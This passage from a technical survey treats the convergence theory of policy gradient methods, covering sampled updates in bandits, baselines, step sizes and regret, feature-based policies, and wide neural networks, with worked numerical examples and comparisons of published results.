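Practical PPO differs from the analyzed versions in ways that affect the gradient. Implementations usually omit the factor $\gamma^t$ from the policy gradient. With $\gamma=0.99$, a decision 500 steps into an episode should have a weight of about 0.007 but receives a weight of 1. Many also rescale the advantages in each batch, which Su and colleagues exclude from their analysis, or stop a round early when the measured KL divergence becomes too large. Checking the divergence on sampled data does not guarantee that the true divergence stays within the limit their theorem assumes.

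Döring and colleagues identify another departure in generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to compute $\hat A$. GAE takes a weighted average of estimates that use one, two, three or more observed rewards before relying on the critic. Each additional reward multiplies an estimate's weight by a factor $\lambda<1$. The standard implementation cuts off the sum at the end of the episode and moves all the remaining weight to the longest estimate. With $\lambda=0.95$ and ten rewards left, that estimate receives 63% of the weight, compared with 8% if the weights are instead rescaled to sum to 1. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task in which the last moments matter most, rescaling the weights made PPO learn substantially faster with otherwise default settings.

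## Learning from sampled rewards

In a bandit, the exact NPG update adjusts every arm's logit according to that arm's advantage, even if the learner has not pulled the arm for a million steps. Most learners have no such information. They see the reward of the action they took and nothing about the others. Suppose a softmax learner pulls arm $a$ and receives a reward $R$. With step size $\eta$, the REINFORCE update is

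$$\theta(a)\leftarrow\theta(a)+\eta\,(1-\pi(a))\,R,\qquad \theta(b)\leftarrow\theta(b)-\eta\,\pi(b)\,R\quad\text{for every other arm } b.$$

This update does not include the reward of arm $b$, so if $R$ is positive, the logit of $b$ falls even if $b$ is the best arm. The update still equals the exact gradient when averaged over all possible pulls, because pulls of $b$ raise its logit by enough to compensate. But a single run includes only some of those pulls, and after the last pull of $b$, there are no more of these increases to offset the decline.

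### Committing too early

A learner commits to an action if it takes only that action from some step on, and it commits too early if that action is not the best one. Suppose the learner has taken the same action at every step so far, and let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that it takes a different one at step $t$. The probability that it never takes a different action is $\prod_t (1-\epsilon_t)$, which is positive exactly when the sum of the $\epsilon_t$ is finite. If $\epsilon_t$ falls like $1/t$, the sum is infinite and the learner is certain to try another action eventually, but if it falls like $1/t^2$ or exponentially, the sum is finite and the learner may never try one.

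A two-armed bandit with fixed rewards of 1 and 0.5 shows the difference. The learner starts with equal probabilities, uses a step size of 1 and has no baseline. In the sampled version of NPG, it divides the reward by the probability of the arm it pulled and adds the result to that arm's logit, leaving the other logit unchanged. This update is correct on average. Suppose the learner pulls the worse arm first. That arm's logit rises by 0.5/0.5 = 1, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second pull adds 0.5/0.73 to the logit and raises the probability to 0.84. The table shows this unlucky sequence under NPG and under the REINFORCE update.

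| Pulls of the worse arm in a row | NPG: probability of the better arm | NPG: chance of such a run | REINFORCE: probability of the better arm | REINFORCE: chance of such a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.244 | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | below $10^{-217}$ | 0.242 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |

Under NPG, about 24% of runs never pull the better arm. After ten pulls of the worse arm, a single pull of the better one would add about 365 to its logit, enough to make the policy choose it almost every time, but the chance that this ever happens is only 0.7%. The average update is correct because it includes this very large correction, even though the correction never occurs in most such runs. Under REINFORCE, the better arm's probability falls only like $1/t$, so the chance of pulling only the worse arm tends to zero.

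Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, proved that this is a general pattern. They studied bandits with positive rewards, observed without noise, and compared softmax gradient ascent, NPG, and a normalized method that divides the gradient by its length. With exact gradients, NPG and the normalized method converge exponentially fast, while softmax gradient ascent converges only at the rate $1/t$. With sampled gradients, softmax gradient ascent still converges to the best arm in probability, but each of the two faster methods has a positive probability of converging to any given arm, including the worst.

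The paper defines the committal rate as how quickly an update rule drives the probabilities of other actions toward zero. This rate creates a trade-off. An algorithm with no outside information about which actions are optimal either converges to the optimum with probability 1, but no faster than $1/t$, or can converge faster but has a positive probability of failing to reach the optimum. Averaging the update over a fixed number of samples does not remove this trade-off. Mei and colleagues instead propose training an ensemble. If each run fails with probability 0.3, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is about 6 in a million, though someone must then identify a run that succeeded.

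### Baselines with equal variance and different limits

A baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) showed that the choice of baseline can also affect which policy training ends with, even between baselines that give the same variance.

Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline give the same variance. Chung and colleagues ran sampled NPG 15 times with each of several baselines on a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy chose the best arm with probability about 0.6%. Some runs ended on the second-best arm with the minimum-variance baseline and with a baseline 0.5 below it. Every run reached the best arm with a baseline 0.5 above it.

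The sign of the update explains this. With a baseline $b$, pulling an arm with reward $r$ changes its logit in proportion to $r-b$. Each pull therefore makes the arm more likely to be chosen again if $b$ is below $r$, whatever the other arms' rewards, and less likely if $b$ is above $r$. In the run with rewards of 1 and 0.5, a fixed baseline of 0.75 would make both possible updates favor the better arm. But choosing 0.75 requires knowing that it lies between the two rewards.

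For two arms with rewards of 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues prove that sampled NPG converges to the better arm in probability if the baseline is less than 1 away from the minimum-variance baseline. If the baseline is more than 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the policy converges to the worse arm with positive probability. With a fixed baseline of −1, a step size of 1 and an initial probability of 25% for the better arm, their formula gives at least a 58% chance that the learner never pulls that arm. In simulations that also used a baseline of −1, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse arm for three increasing step sizes. They also construct a three-armed bandit in which the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal arm, while another baseline with larger variance leads to the best arm with probability 1.

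The usual baseline in practice is the policy's own expected reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that sampled NPG with this baseline converges to an optimal policy at a rate of $1/t$. The variance remains unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain the convergence. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. After ten unlucky pulls in the two-armed run, the policy's expected reward is 0.501. Another pull of the worse arm, which gives a reward of 0.5, would then lower that arm's logit slightly instead of raising it by 0.5, as it would without a baseline.

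### Convergence of the sampled softmax gradient

Ordinary softmax gradient ascent doesn't need a baseline to avoid committing permanently to one arm. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved that it converges to the best arm with probability 1 with a small enough constant step size, and that its shortfall in expected reward decreases at the rate $1/t$. The steps don't need to shrink over time to suppress noise, as they do in standard theory for noisy gradients, because the noise fades as the policy approaches any single arm. This happens because the factor $1-\pi(a)$ makes the update for a frequently pulled arm small. The same factor prevents any arm's probability from falling faster than $1/t$, so the learner pulls every arm infinitely often.

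The permitted steps are tiny. For four arms, a gap of 0.15 between the best two and rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem requires a step size below about 0.00007. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Small steps no more*, removed the limit. Their theorem covers any constant step size, provided that no two arms have the same mean reward. Large steps can lower the expected reward again and again, so the proof cannot rely on steady improvement. It counts pulls instead:

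1. If the learner pulls an arm only finitely often, the sum of that arm's probabilities over time is finite. Every change to its logit is at most proportional to that probability or comes from one of the finitely many pulls, so the logit stays bounded.
2. At least two arms receive infinitely many pulls. If only one did, all the other logits would stay bounded. The probability of leaving that arm would have a finite sum, so its own logit would stay bounded too. Every arm would then keep a probability above some positive level, and the learner would pull them all infinitely often, which is a contradiction.
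3. Suppose that the best arm receives only finitely many pulls. Among the arms with infinitely many, the worst eventually pays less than the policy's average, so its logit stays bounded from above. The best arm's logit is bounded from below, so the ratio of the worst arm's probability to the best arm's is bounded. But the worst arm's probabilities have an infinite sum and the best arm's a finite one, which is impossible.
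4. The best arm therefore receives infinitely many pulls. The proof then eliminates the other arms one at a time, starting with the worst.

### How long a run can stay on the wrong arm

Convergence with probability 1, like other results about the limit, does not bound the number of steps, and some runs can take vastly longer than others to find the best arm.

Convergence can be extremely slow when the step size is large. Take the arms that pay 1 and 0.5 again, with equal initial probabilities, the REINFORCE update and a step size of 100. Half of all runs pull the worse arm first. That pull raises its logit by 25 and lowers the other by 25, so the better arm's probability drops to about $2\times10^{-22}$ and keeps falling with every further pull of the worse arm. The chance of pulling the better arm at least once in the next $10^{21}$ steps is about 3%, and it takes more than $10^{49}$ steps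 to reach 50%. The theorem applies to these runs too, so they do eventually converge.

The simulations in *Small steps no more* show a milder version of this. The bandit had four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and a little noise, and each run lasted a million steps. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs came within a millionth of the optimum. With a step size of 100, one run in ten was still far from it at the end, and with 1,000, three in ten were. The runs that succeeded finished closer to the optimum with larger steps, so larger steps speed up the end of training but make a long delay before it more likely. The paper proves that the average shortfall is of order $\ln T/T$, but only from some unspecified time onward, after the run has already found the best arm.

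### Regret and the size of the steps

Regret measures what happens before that time. It is the expected reward a learner loses over $n$ pulls, compared with always pulling the best arm. If the expected shortfall falls like $1/t$, regret grows like $\ln n$. Convergence with probability 1 does not guarantee logarithmic regret. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the chance that the better arm is still untried after $t$ steps falls roughly like $t^{-1/\eta}$. With a step size of 2, this is $1/\sqrt t$, so these unlucky runs alone make regret grow at least like $\sqrt n$.

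Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, gives an explicit bound. With $k$ arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and smallest and largest gaps $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ between the best arm and an inferior one, the condition is

$$\eta\le\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\ln(nk)}.$$

The regret is then at most of order $k\ln k\,\ln n/\eta$. Small steps keep the logit of the best arm from falling far behind any other by bad luck. Halving the smallest gap, with the largest unchanged, quarters the largest permitted step size and so quadruples the bound at that step size. For arms with mean rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a million pulls, the step size can be at most about $2\times10^{-5}$. The regret bound is then about 2 million, ignoring its unspecified constant factor, but always pulling the worst arm would lose only 1 million, so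 the bound is not useful for a run of that length.

Lattimore also notes that Baudry and colleagues found a small flaw in the regret argument of *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. The corrected argument probably gives regret that grows like a power of $\ln n$ rather than $\ln n$ itself.

The square of the gap is not just a product of the proof technique. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore studies a continuous-time approximation in which random motion replaces individual samples. A step size just below the gap gives nearly optimal regret with two arms, but it can fail badly with more. The difficult case has a best arm, a second arm that is worse by a small $\Delta$, and a group of much worse arms whose number grows with the logarithm of $n/\Delta$. If the step size is larger than a constant times $\Delta^2$ and smaller than a constant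 divided by $k$, the regret is proportional to $n\Delta$, as if the learner had pulled the second arm for a fixed share of the time.

In this case both good arms beat the policy's average reward at first, so both gain probability at the expense of the bad ones. Whichever good arm is slightly ahead gets more pulls and gains faster, and because the two are almost indistinguishable, noise determines which one leads. By the time the bad arms have negligible probability, one of the good arms has nearly all of it, and the reward gap that could reverse the outcome is tiny. Lattimore's simulations show the same behavior with ordinary discrete steps and $\Delta=0.002$, but suggest that it does not occur with only three arms.

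Such a learner loses only $\Delta$ per pull, so its policy is ε-optimal whenever $\epsilon \ge \Delta$, even though it almost always takes a suboptimal action. We therefore cannot infer from a guarantee of near-optimal reward which of two actions with nearly equal rewards a trained policy will choose.

Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove logarithmic regret under a much weaker condition. With rewards between 0 and 1, a step size of at most $\Delta_{\min}/(2k)$ is enough, however long the run. For the three arms with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, that permits a step size of 0.033, about 1,500 times Lattimore's. The bound on regret over a million pulls is then about 4,300, or 0.004 per pull, which is informative. But one term in the bound grows exponentially with the number of arms. With 20 arms and the same smallest and largest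 gaps, the bound exceeds $10^{23}$. The result doesn't contradict Lattimore's lower bound because the difficult case has so many arms that the exponential term is larger than the number of pulls.

| Result | Condition on a constant step size | Largest step for rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 | What the theorem leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, small steps | Order $\Delta_{\min}^2/k^{3/2}$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ | The constant in the rate |
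| *Small steps no more* | None | Any | When a run finds the best arm |
| Lattimore, discrete time | Order $\Delta_{\min}^2/(\Delta_{\max}\ln(nk))$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ for $n=10^6$ | Runs too short for the bound to bite |
| Jia and Ouyang | $\Delta_{\min}/(2k)$ | 0.033 | Problems with many arms |

Every condition with a finite-time bound depends on the smallest gap, which the learner does not know. Lattimore points out that the steps could grow once the best arm has pulled ahead, but the learner cannot tell when that happens because it does not know which arm is best.

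### From one state to many

The bandit results also apply to a contextual bandit with finitely many contexts and separate logits for each, because the learner is then running an independent bandit in each context. The policy for a context is updated only when that context appears, so a context that makes up 0.1% of the data takes a thousand times as many steps to converge as it would alone. This argument no longer holds when contexts share parameters, as they do in a neural network, because an update for one context then changes the policy in others.

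Problems with several time steps add two difficulties. First, the ranking of actions in an MDP can change during training, as in the chain of Li and colleagues, whereas the proof of *Small steps no more* ranks the arms by fixed mean rewards. If the learner already rarely chooses the action that eventually becomes best, it must rediscover that action by chance. Second, the learner gets no corrections in states it never reaches, as in the chain with a single reward at the far end. *Small steps no more* states that its analysis does not immediately extend beyond bandits. Earlier proofs of global convergence with sampled gradients, which it reviews, all require decaying or sufficiently small step sizes, and some add regularization or variance reduction.

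The negative findings extend more readily to problems with several states. Mei and colleagues state that their main results extend to finite MDPs, and Chung and colleagues observed in experiments with several states that baselines of equal variance again led to quite different performance. Chung and colleagues also prove that, for bandits, sampled NPG converges to the best arm in probability if a separate sampling rule keeps the probability of trying each action high enough. In long problems, this remedy requires far more samples. If every action has at least a 1% chance of being tried, a particular sequence of ten actions that are each at that minimum still occurs only about once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

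### Errors in a learned critic

The effect of a critic's errors depends on how the update uses the critic. If the critic supplies only the baseline, its errors don't change the average update. They can still affect where training ends, because a critic that underestimates the policy's value sets a low baseline, which encourages the policy to commit to an action early. For bandits, Jia and Ouyang's theorem covers a baseline learned from past rewards, as long as the baseline does not depend on the current action. The theorem also requires a step size that is small enough given the size of the rewards after the baseline is subtracted.

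A policy trained on a critic's estimates instead of observed returns can settle on the wrong actions. Suppose every estimated action value is within $e$ of the true one, and the trained policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. Another action can then be better by at most $2e$, with $e$ from the error in its own estimate and $e$ from the error in the chosen action's. By the performance difference lemma, the policy's return is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum. With $\gamma=0.99$, $e=0.1$ and rewards of at most 1, that is 20 out of a maximum return of 100. Reducing this bound requires a more accurate critic rather than more training of the policy.

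A uniform bound on the error is also hard to ensure, because the critic learns from the actions that the policy takes. The policy takes an overestimated action more often, which gives the critic data to correct the error, but it avoids an underestimated action, so that error persists. For example, suppose one arm has a mean reward of 1, but the critic estimates its value at 0.3 after an unlucky reward and correctly estimates the other arm's value at 0.5. NPG with these estimates widens the logit gap by $0.2\eta$ per step, so the better arm's probability falls exponentially. Starting from equal probabilities, the chance that the learner never pulls the better arm again is about 1% with a step size of 1 and 30% with a step size of 5. This update avoids the huge corrections of sampled NPG because it never divides by a small probability, but it can still make the policy converge to the worse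 arm.

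## Policies built on fixed features

When there are too many states and actions for a table of logits, the usual alternative is to describe each state-action pair by a short list of numbers, called features, and compute the logit from them. If $\phi(s,a)$ is a vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ a vector of $d$ parameters, a log-linear policy is

$$\pi_\theta(a|s)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a'))}.$$

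The designer fixes the features before training, and training adjusts only $\theta$. A table is the special case in which each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

Sharing parameters lets a learner apply what it learns in one state to similar states it has never visited. But with far fewer parameters than state-action pairs, the policy class may not contain an optimal policy or even a near-optimal one. Sharing also means that changing $\theta$ by $v$ changes the logit of every action $a$ in every state $s$ by $v\cdot\phi(s,a)$, so an update that makes one good action more likely can make a better one less likely.

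### Three actions and one feature

Suppose a bandit has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and each action has a single feature, so the policy has only one parameter.

With features of 2, 1 and 0, the logits are $2\theta$, $\theta$ and 0. Writing $x=e^\theta$, the expected reward is $(x^2+0.9x)/(x^2+x+1)$, which increases with $\theta$ and tends to 1. Starting from equal probabilities, gradient ascent with a step size of 0.4 reaches an expected reward of 0.99 in about 130 steps, even though no multiple of the features matches the rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The least-squares fit, 0.58 times the features, predicts 1.16, 0.58 and 0.

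Swapping the first two features, so that they are 1, 2 and 0, puts the best action's logit between the other two for every value of $\theta$. The best action is therefore never the most likely one, and its probability never exceeds 1/3. The expected reward, $(x+0.9x^2)/(x^2+x+1)$, has a single peak of about 0.903 at $x\approx18.5$. At this peak the policy takes the best action about 5% of the time and the second-best about 95%.

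Gradient ascent with small steps converges to the best policy in its class from any starting point. If it starts from equal probabilities, however, it reduces the best action's probability from 33% to 5%. The policy loses little reward only because the second action is nearly as good as the first. If the second action had a reward of 0.1, the same features would limit the expected reward to about 0.37.

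### Compatible function approximation

For a log-linear policy, the regression that gives the NPG direction fits the advantages with centered features,

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)=\phi(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)}[\phi(s,a')],$$

and NPG adds a multiple of the fitted weights $w$ to $\theta$. Sutton and colleagues called this kind of fit compatible function approximation, because its features are the directions in which the policy can change. At the least-squares solution, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the features. Replacing the true advantages with the fitted ones therefore leaves the policy gradient exactly the same, however poor the fit.

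A poor fit can still misdirect NPG, because each step multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of its fitted advantage, and the fitted advantages may rank the actions wrongly. The compatible function approximation error is the average squared error that remains after the best fit.

Agarwal and colleagues also analyze a variant, Q-NPG, which fits action values using the original features, whereas NPG fits advantages using centered features. The two methods produce the same policies if the compatible function approximation error is zero, but not in general. In the three-action bandit with features of 1, 2 and 0, the weight NPG fits turns negative once $\theta$ passes the peak, so with moderate steps NPG converges to the peak reward of 0.903. The weight Q-NPG fits is $(1+1.8x)/(1+4x)$, which is always positive, so Q-NPG increases $\theta$ forever and converges to the second-best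 action, with a reward of 0.9.

### The bound and its four quantities

For log-linear policies with two actions per state, and leaving out constants, Agarwal and colleagues bound the shortfall after $T$ steps of NPG by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}+D\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}.$$

Only the last term shrinks with more steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, it falls to 1 after 10,000 steps. The rest is an error floor that depends on four quantities:

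- The estimation error $\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the extra squared error that results from fitting the weights to a limited amount of data. It falls like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples. Because it appears under a square root, halving its contribution to the floor takes 16 times as much data.
- The approximation error $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared error of the best possible weights. More data cannot reduce it, but better features can.
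- The condition number $\kappa$ measures how well the training data cover the features. For each direction in feature space, compare the average squared feature value in the states that an optimal policy visits with the same average in the training data. The largest ratio is $\kappa$. If an optimal policy relies on a feature that the data rarely contain, a small estimation error in that feature's weight can be costly.
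- The mismatch coefficient $D$, familiar from the earlier bounds, measures how well training covers the states that an optimal policy visits.

Both $\kappa$ and $D$ are needed because the regression uses one distribution of states while the shortfall depends on another. Agarwal and colleagues give a more general result in terms of transfer error. To find this error, take the weights that best fit the training distribution and average their squared error over the states that an optimal policy visits. Suppose the fit is perfect except in one kind of state, where the squared error is 1, and that this kind makes up 1% of the training data but half of the states an optimal policy visits. The approximation error is then 0.01, but the transfer error is 0.5. The product $D\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is an upper bound on the transfer error, but it can be far too large. If training omits a state, $D$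 is infinite, yet the transfer error is zero if the fitted weights are exact there as well.

The best case is when every policy's value function is exactly linear in the features. The approximation error is then zero, so the bound no longer depends on $D$. Agarwal and colleagues note that there is always a starting distribution for which $\kappa$ is at most on the order of $d$, and that one can construct it from the features alone, without knowing an optimal policy. With that distribution, a problem with $10^{45}$ states and 1,000 features that met the linearity condition would have a $\kappa$ of around 1,000, whereas $D$ for chess with uniform starts is at least $10^{43}$. Training must still be able to start from the states this distribution requires.

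The guarantee is relative to a comparator, which can be any fixed policy, such as an optimal policy or the best policy in the class. The proof for tabular NPG tracked the KL divergence from an optimal policy to the current one, and the same argument works with any comparator in place of the optimal policy. Here the updates use fitted advantages, so a step may lower the reward. The proof then needs step sizes of order $1/\sqrt T$, so the last term falls like $1/\sqrt T$ and not $1/T$. A weaker comparator can make the bound more useful, because the relevant states are then the ones that comparator visits.

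Older bounds for approximate policy iteration depend on the largest error in any state, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Nobody can check the largest error over $10^{45}$ states. The NPG bound is much easier to apply in principle because it depends on average error, which standard regression theory can bound, but its floor can still be very high. With $\gamma=0.99$, $D=1$ and unlimited data, a floor of 1 requires a typical error of 0.001 in values that range up to 100. A typical error of 1 gives a floor of 1,000, which is ten times the largest possible shortfall.

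### Similar errors, different outcomes

The bound shows that NPG does well when the approximation error is small, but it doesn't show that NPG does badly when the error is large. In the bandit with features of 2, 1 and 0, the average squared error over the three actions is about 0.043, so the bound's floor is about 0.2 before constants. The policy still reaches the maximum reward.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, argue that approximation error is the wrong quantity for predicting whether training reaches an optimal policy. They use a four-action bandit with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and feature vectors $(0,-2)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,0)$. They then swap two actions' vectors and train again from the same starting point, using exact gradients. The approximation error here is the square root of the summed squared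 errors of the best linear fit. The fourth column gives the same error when the fit can include a constant.

| Feature vectors | Rewards reached by softmax gradient / NPG | Approximation error | Error with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 9 / 9 | 14.23 | 0.32 |
| Exchanged between the actions paying 8 and 7 | 8 / 9 | 14.32 | 1.58 |
| Exchanged between the actions paying 9 and 8 | 9 / 8 | 14.56 | 0.63 |

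The approximation errors are nearly equal, and all are larger than 3, the largest possible shortfall, but the outcomes differ. The outcomes also differ between the two algorithms, so no property of the features alone can determine the outcome for both.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because most of each error comes from the rewards' common level. Failing to fit that level is harmless, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change a softmax policy. When the fit can include a constant, the errors are no longer similar, and softmax gradient ascent fails only in the case with the largest error. The three-action bandit gives clearer evidence. Features of 10, 1 and 0 fit the rewards worse than features of 1, 2 and 0, with an error of 0.80 compared with 0.49 (0.59 compared with 0.45 if the fit includes a constant). But gradient ascent reaches a reward of 1 with the first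 set and only 0.903 with the second.

### When natural policy gradient finds the best action

For NPG, Mei and colleagues prove an exact condition. Their version fits the rewards with equal weight on every action, so the fit is the same at every step. If $\hat r(a)$ is the fitted reward of action $a$ and $a^*$ is the best action, each step multiplies the ratio $\pi(a^*)/\pi(a)$ by

$$e^{\eta(\hat r(a^*)-\hat r(a))}.$$

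NPG therefore reaches the optimum from every starting point if and only if the best action also has the highest fitted reward, and it then converges exponentially fast. If the best action ties with another for the highest fitted reward, the ratio of their probabilities never changes.

With the original feature vectors, the fitted rewards are 4.4, −0.8, −2.2 and 1.6. These are poor estimates of the true rewards, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and they rank the worst action second. But they rank the best action first, which is enough for NPG to converge to it. Swapping the feature vectors of the two best actions changes the fitted rewards to −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, so NPG converges to the action with reward 8.

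Under this condition, how much approximation error is tolerable depends on the gap between the best action and the rest. If every fitted reward is within $e$ of the true one and the best action's true reward exceeds every other by more than $2e$, that action also has the highest fitted reward, so NPG reaches the optimum exactly. When two actions are almost equally good, a tiny error can reverse their order, but choosing the wrong one then loses little reward.

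The equivalence holds only when all actions are weighted equally. NPG as Agarwal and colleagues define it weights each action by its probability under the current policy, so its fit changes during training. In the three-action bandit with features of 1, 2 and 0, equal weighting leads to a reward of 0.9 and policy weighting leads to 0.903.

### When softmax gradient finds the best action

Softmax gradient ascent contains no regression, so its connection to approximation error is weaker still. In place of a good fit, Mei and colleagues require that some linear function of the features rank the actions in the same order as the rewards. Suppose the weights $w$ define such a function, $r'(a)=w\cdot\phi(a)$. The slope of the expected reward in the direction $w$ is then the covariance of $r'$ and $r$ under the policy,

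$$\sum_{i<j}\pi(i)\,\pi(j)\,\big(r'(i)-r'(j)\big)\big(r(i)-r(j)\big).$$

The two differences in each term have the same sign, so if the rewards differ, the slope is positive at every finite $\theta$. Training therefore cannot stop at any finite $\theta$, and with small steps along the exact gradient, the policy approaches one that always takes a single action.

With one feature, that action must be the best one, because every step moves the only parameter in the right direction. This argument applies to feature values of 2, 1 and 0, but not to 1, 2 and 0, because no multiple of those values has the same order as the rewards.

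With more features, the policy can settle on the wrong action. Mei and colleagues tried to exclude this by requiring each action's feature vector to have a larger dot product with itself than with any other action's vector. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* reports that they later found a counterexample to their own theorem, and supplies a stronger condition. For three actions numbered from best to worst, it is

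$$(\phi_2-\phi_3)\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_3)>0.$$

An example from the same paper shows what the condition does. Three actions have rewards of 12, 8 and 4 and feature vectors $(8,0)$, $(2,5)$ and $(2,1)$. The weights $(1.5,1)$ reproduce the rewards exactly, so the approximation error is zero. Suppose the policy almost always takes the action with reward 8 and otherwise mostly takes the one with reward 4. The average reward is then slightly below 8, so the update strengthens the middle action relative to the worst, which moves $\theta$ in the direction $\phi_2-\phi_3=(0,4)$. The logit gap between the best and worst actions changes in proportion to $(\phi_1-\phi_3)\cdot(0,4)=(6,-1)\cdot(0,4)=-4$, so the best action becomes less likely relative to the worst.

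The best action's own contribution to the gradient pushes in the opposite direction, but only in proportion to that action's probability. While the best action is less than about a tenth as likely as the worst, its probability keeps falling, and from some starting points training ends at a reward of 8. Softmax gradient ascent therefore doesn't always find the optimum, even when the reward is exactly linear in the features, which answers a question Agarwal and colleagues had left open.

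If the dot product is positive, strengthening the middle action also helps the best action against the worst. The proof for three actions uses this to rule out the bad ending:

1. Suppose the policy converges to the middle action. With small exact steps the reward never falls, so it must stay below that action's reward throughout.
2. The update then raises the best action's logit relative to the worst's at every step, and the ratio of their probabilities grows without limit.
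3. Eventually almost all departures from the middle action go to the best one, so the average reward exceeds the middle action's reward, which contradicts step 1.

For more than three actions, the paper's condition applies to all actions $i$, $j$ and $k$ where $i$ has a higher reward than both $j$ and $k$. It requires $(\phi_i-\phi_j)\cdot(\phi_{a^*}-\phi_k)$ to be positive if $i$ is the best action or $j=k$, and at least zero otherwise. Tabular policies always satisfy it. With 100 actions and general features, this is more than 300,000 inequalities. A designer cannot check them in advance, because they depend on the true ranking of the actions by reward.

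The paper calls both of its conditions for three actions necessary, but only in the sense that if one is dropped and the other kept, training fails on some bandit from some starting point. Training can still succeed when a condition is broken. Mei and colleagues report a bandit with six actions in which no linear function of the features puts the actions in the right order, yet softmax gradient ascent reached the best action from the starting point they tried. In the bandit with four actions, swapping the vectors of the two best actions violates the stronger condition too, since $(\phi_1-\phi_2)\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_3)=-1$, so the success in the table doesn't guarantee success from other starting points. Mei and colleagues also cite a proof that some choices of features and rewards create exponentially many suboptimal local maxima.

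*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* proves that, under the same conditions, a learner that sees only sampled rewards also converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size. This extends the tabular result of *Small steps no more*. As in the tabular case, the theorem doesn't bound how long a run takes to find that action. The paper gives a $1/T$ rate for small steps, but it depends on the best action's lowest probability during training.

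### More than one state

Both papers prove their ordering results for a single state and leave MDPs to future work. Part of the argument also applies to contextual bandits. If one set of weights ranks the actions correctly in every context, the covariance is always nonnegative, so moving the parameters in the direction of those weights still raises the expected reward. The proofs that training picks the best action do not cover updates from several contexts that pull shared parameters in different directions.

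In an MDP, the current policy's action values take the place of the rewards, and they change during training. Mei and colleagues sketch a result that might still hold if one set of weights ranks the actions in every state as the optimal action values do. When the current policy is already good enough for its own action values to have that order, each update moves $\theta$ further in the direction of those weights. This suggests that an optimal policy would attract nearby policies, but the argument does not apply to policies that start far away. In the chain of Li and colleagues, for example, the action values start in the wrong order, so the gradient at first favors the wrong actions even when each action has its own logit.

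## Convergence theorems for neural networks

A neural network's features change as it trains, so a theorem about fixed features doesn't apply to it directly. Proofs of global optimality for neural policies therefore either assume a network so wide that its features barely change, study the limit of infinitely many neurons, or leave the architecture unspecified and make assumptions about the policy's gradients.

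### Wide networks that behave like linear models

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, compute each action's logit by applying a two-layer network to a vector $x$ of length 1 that describes the state and the action. Up to a scale factor, the logit is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m b_i\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x),$$

where $m$ is the width, the number of neurons. Each output weight $b_i$ is 1 or −1 at random and never changes. Training adjusts only the vectors $w_i$, which start as random vectors of length about 1. After each update, a projection keeps the weights, taken together, within a distance $R$ of their starting point.

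This keeps each neuron's weights close to their initial values. With $R=10$ and a million neurons, the typical movement is at most $10/\sqrt{10^6}=0.01$. The output can still change by as much as 10, because a million small changes can add up. But a neuron switches on or off for an input only if $w_i\cdot x$ changes sign. With 100 input dimensions, $w_i\cdot x$ starts with a typical size of 0.1, so if every neuron moves by 0.01, at most about 8% of them can switch for a given input. With $10^8$ neurons, each moves a tenth as far and at most 0.8% can switch. As the width grows, the network approaches a linear function of its weights, with features fixed at their random initial values. Researchers call this lazy training, or the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime.

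The proof can then follow the one for NPG with log-linear policies and add an error term for the neurons that do switch. Wang and colleagues also give the actor and the critic the same architecture and initial weights, so the critic's features nearly match the directions in which the policy can change. This makes the critic approximately compatible in the sense of Sutton and colleagues.

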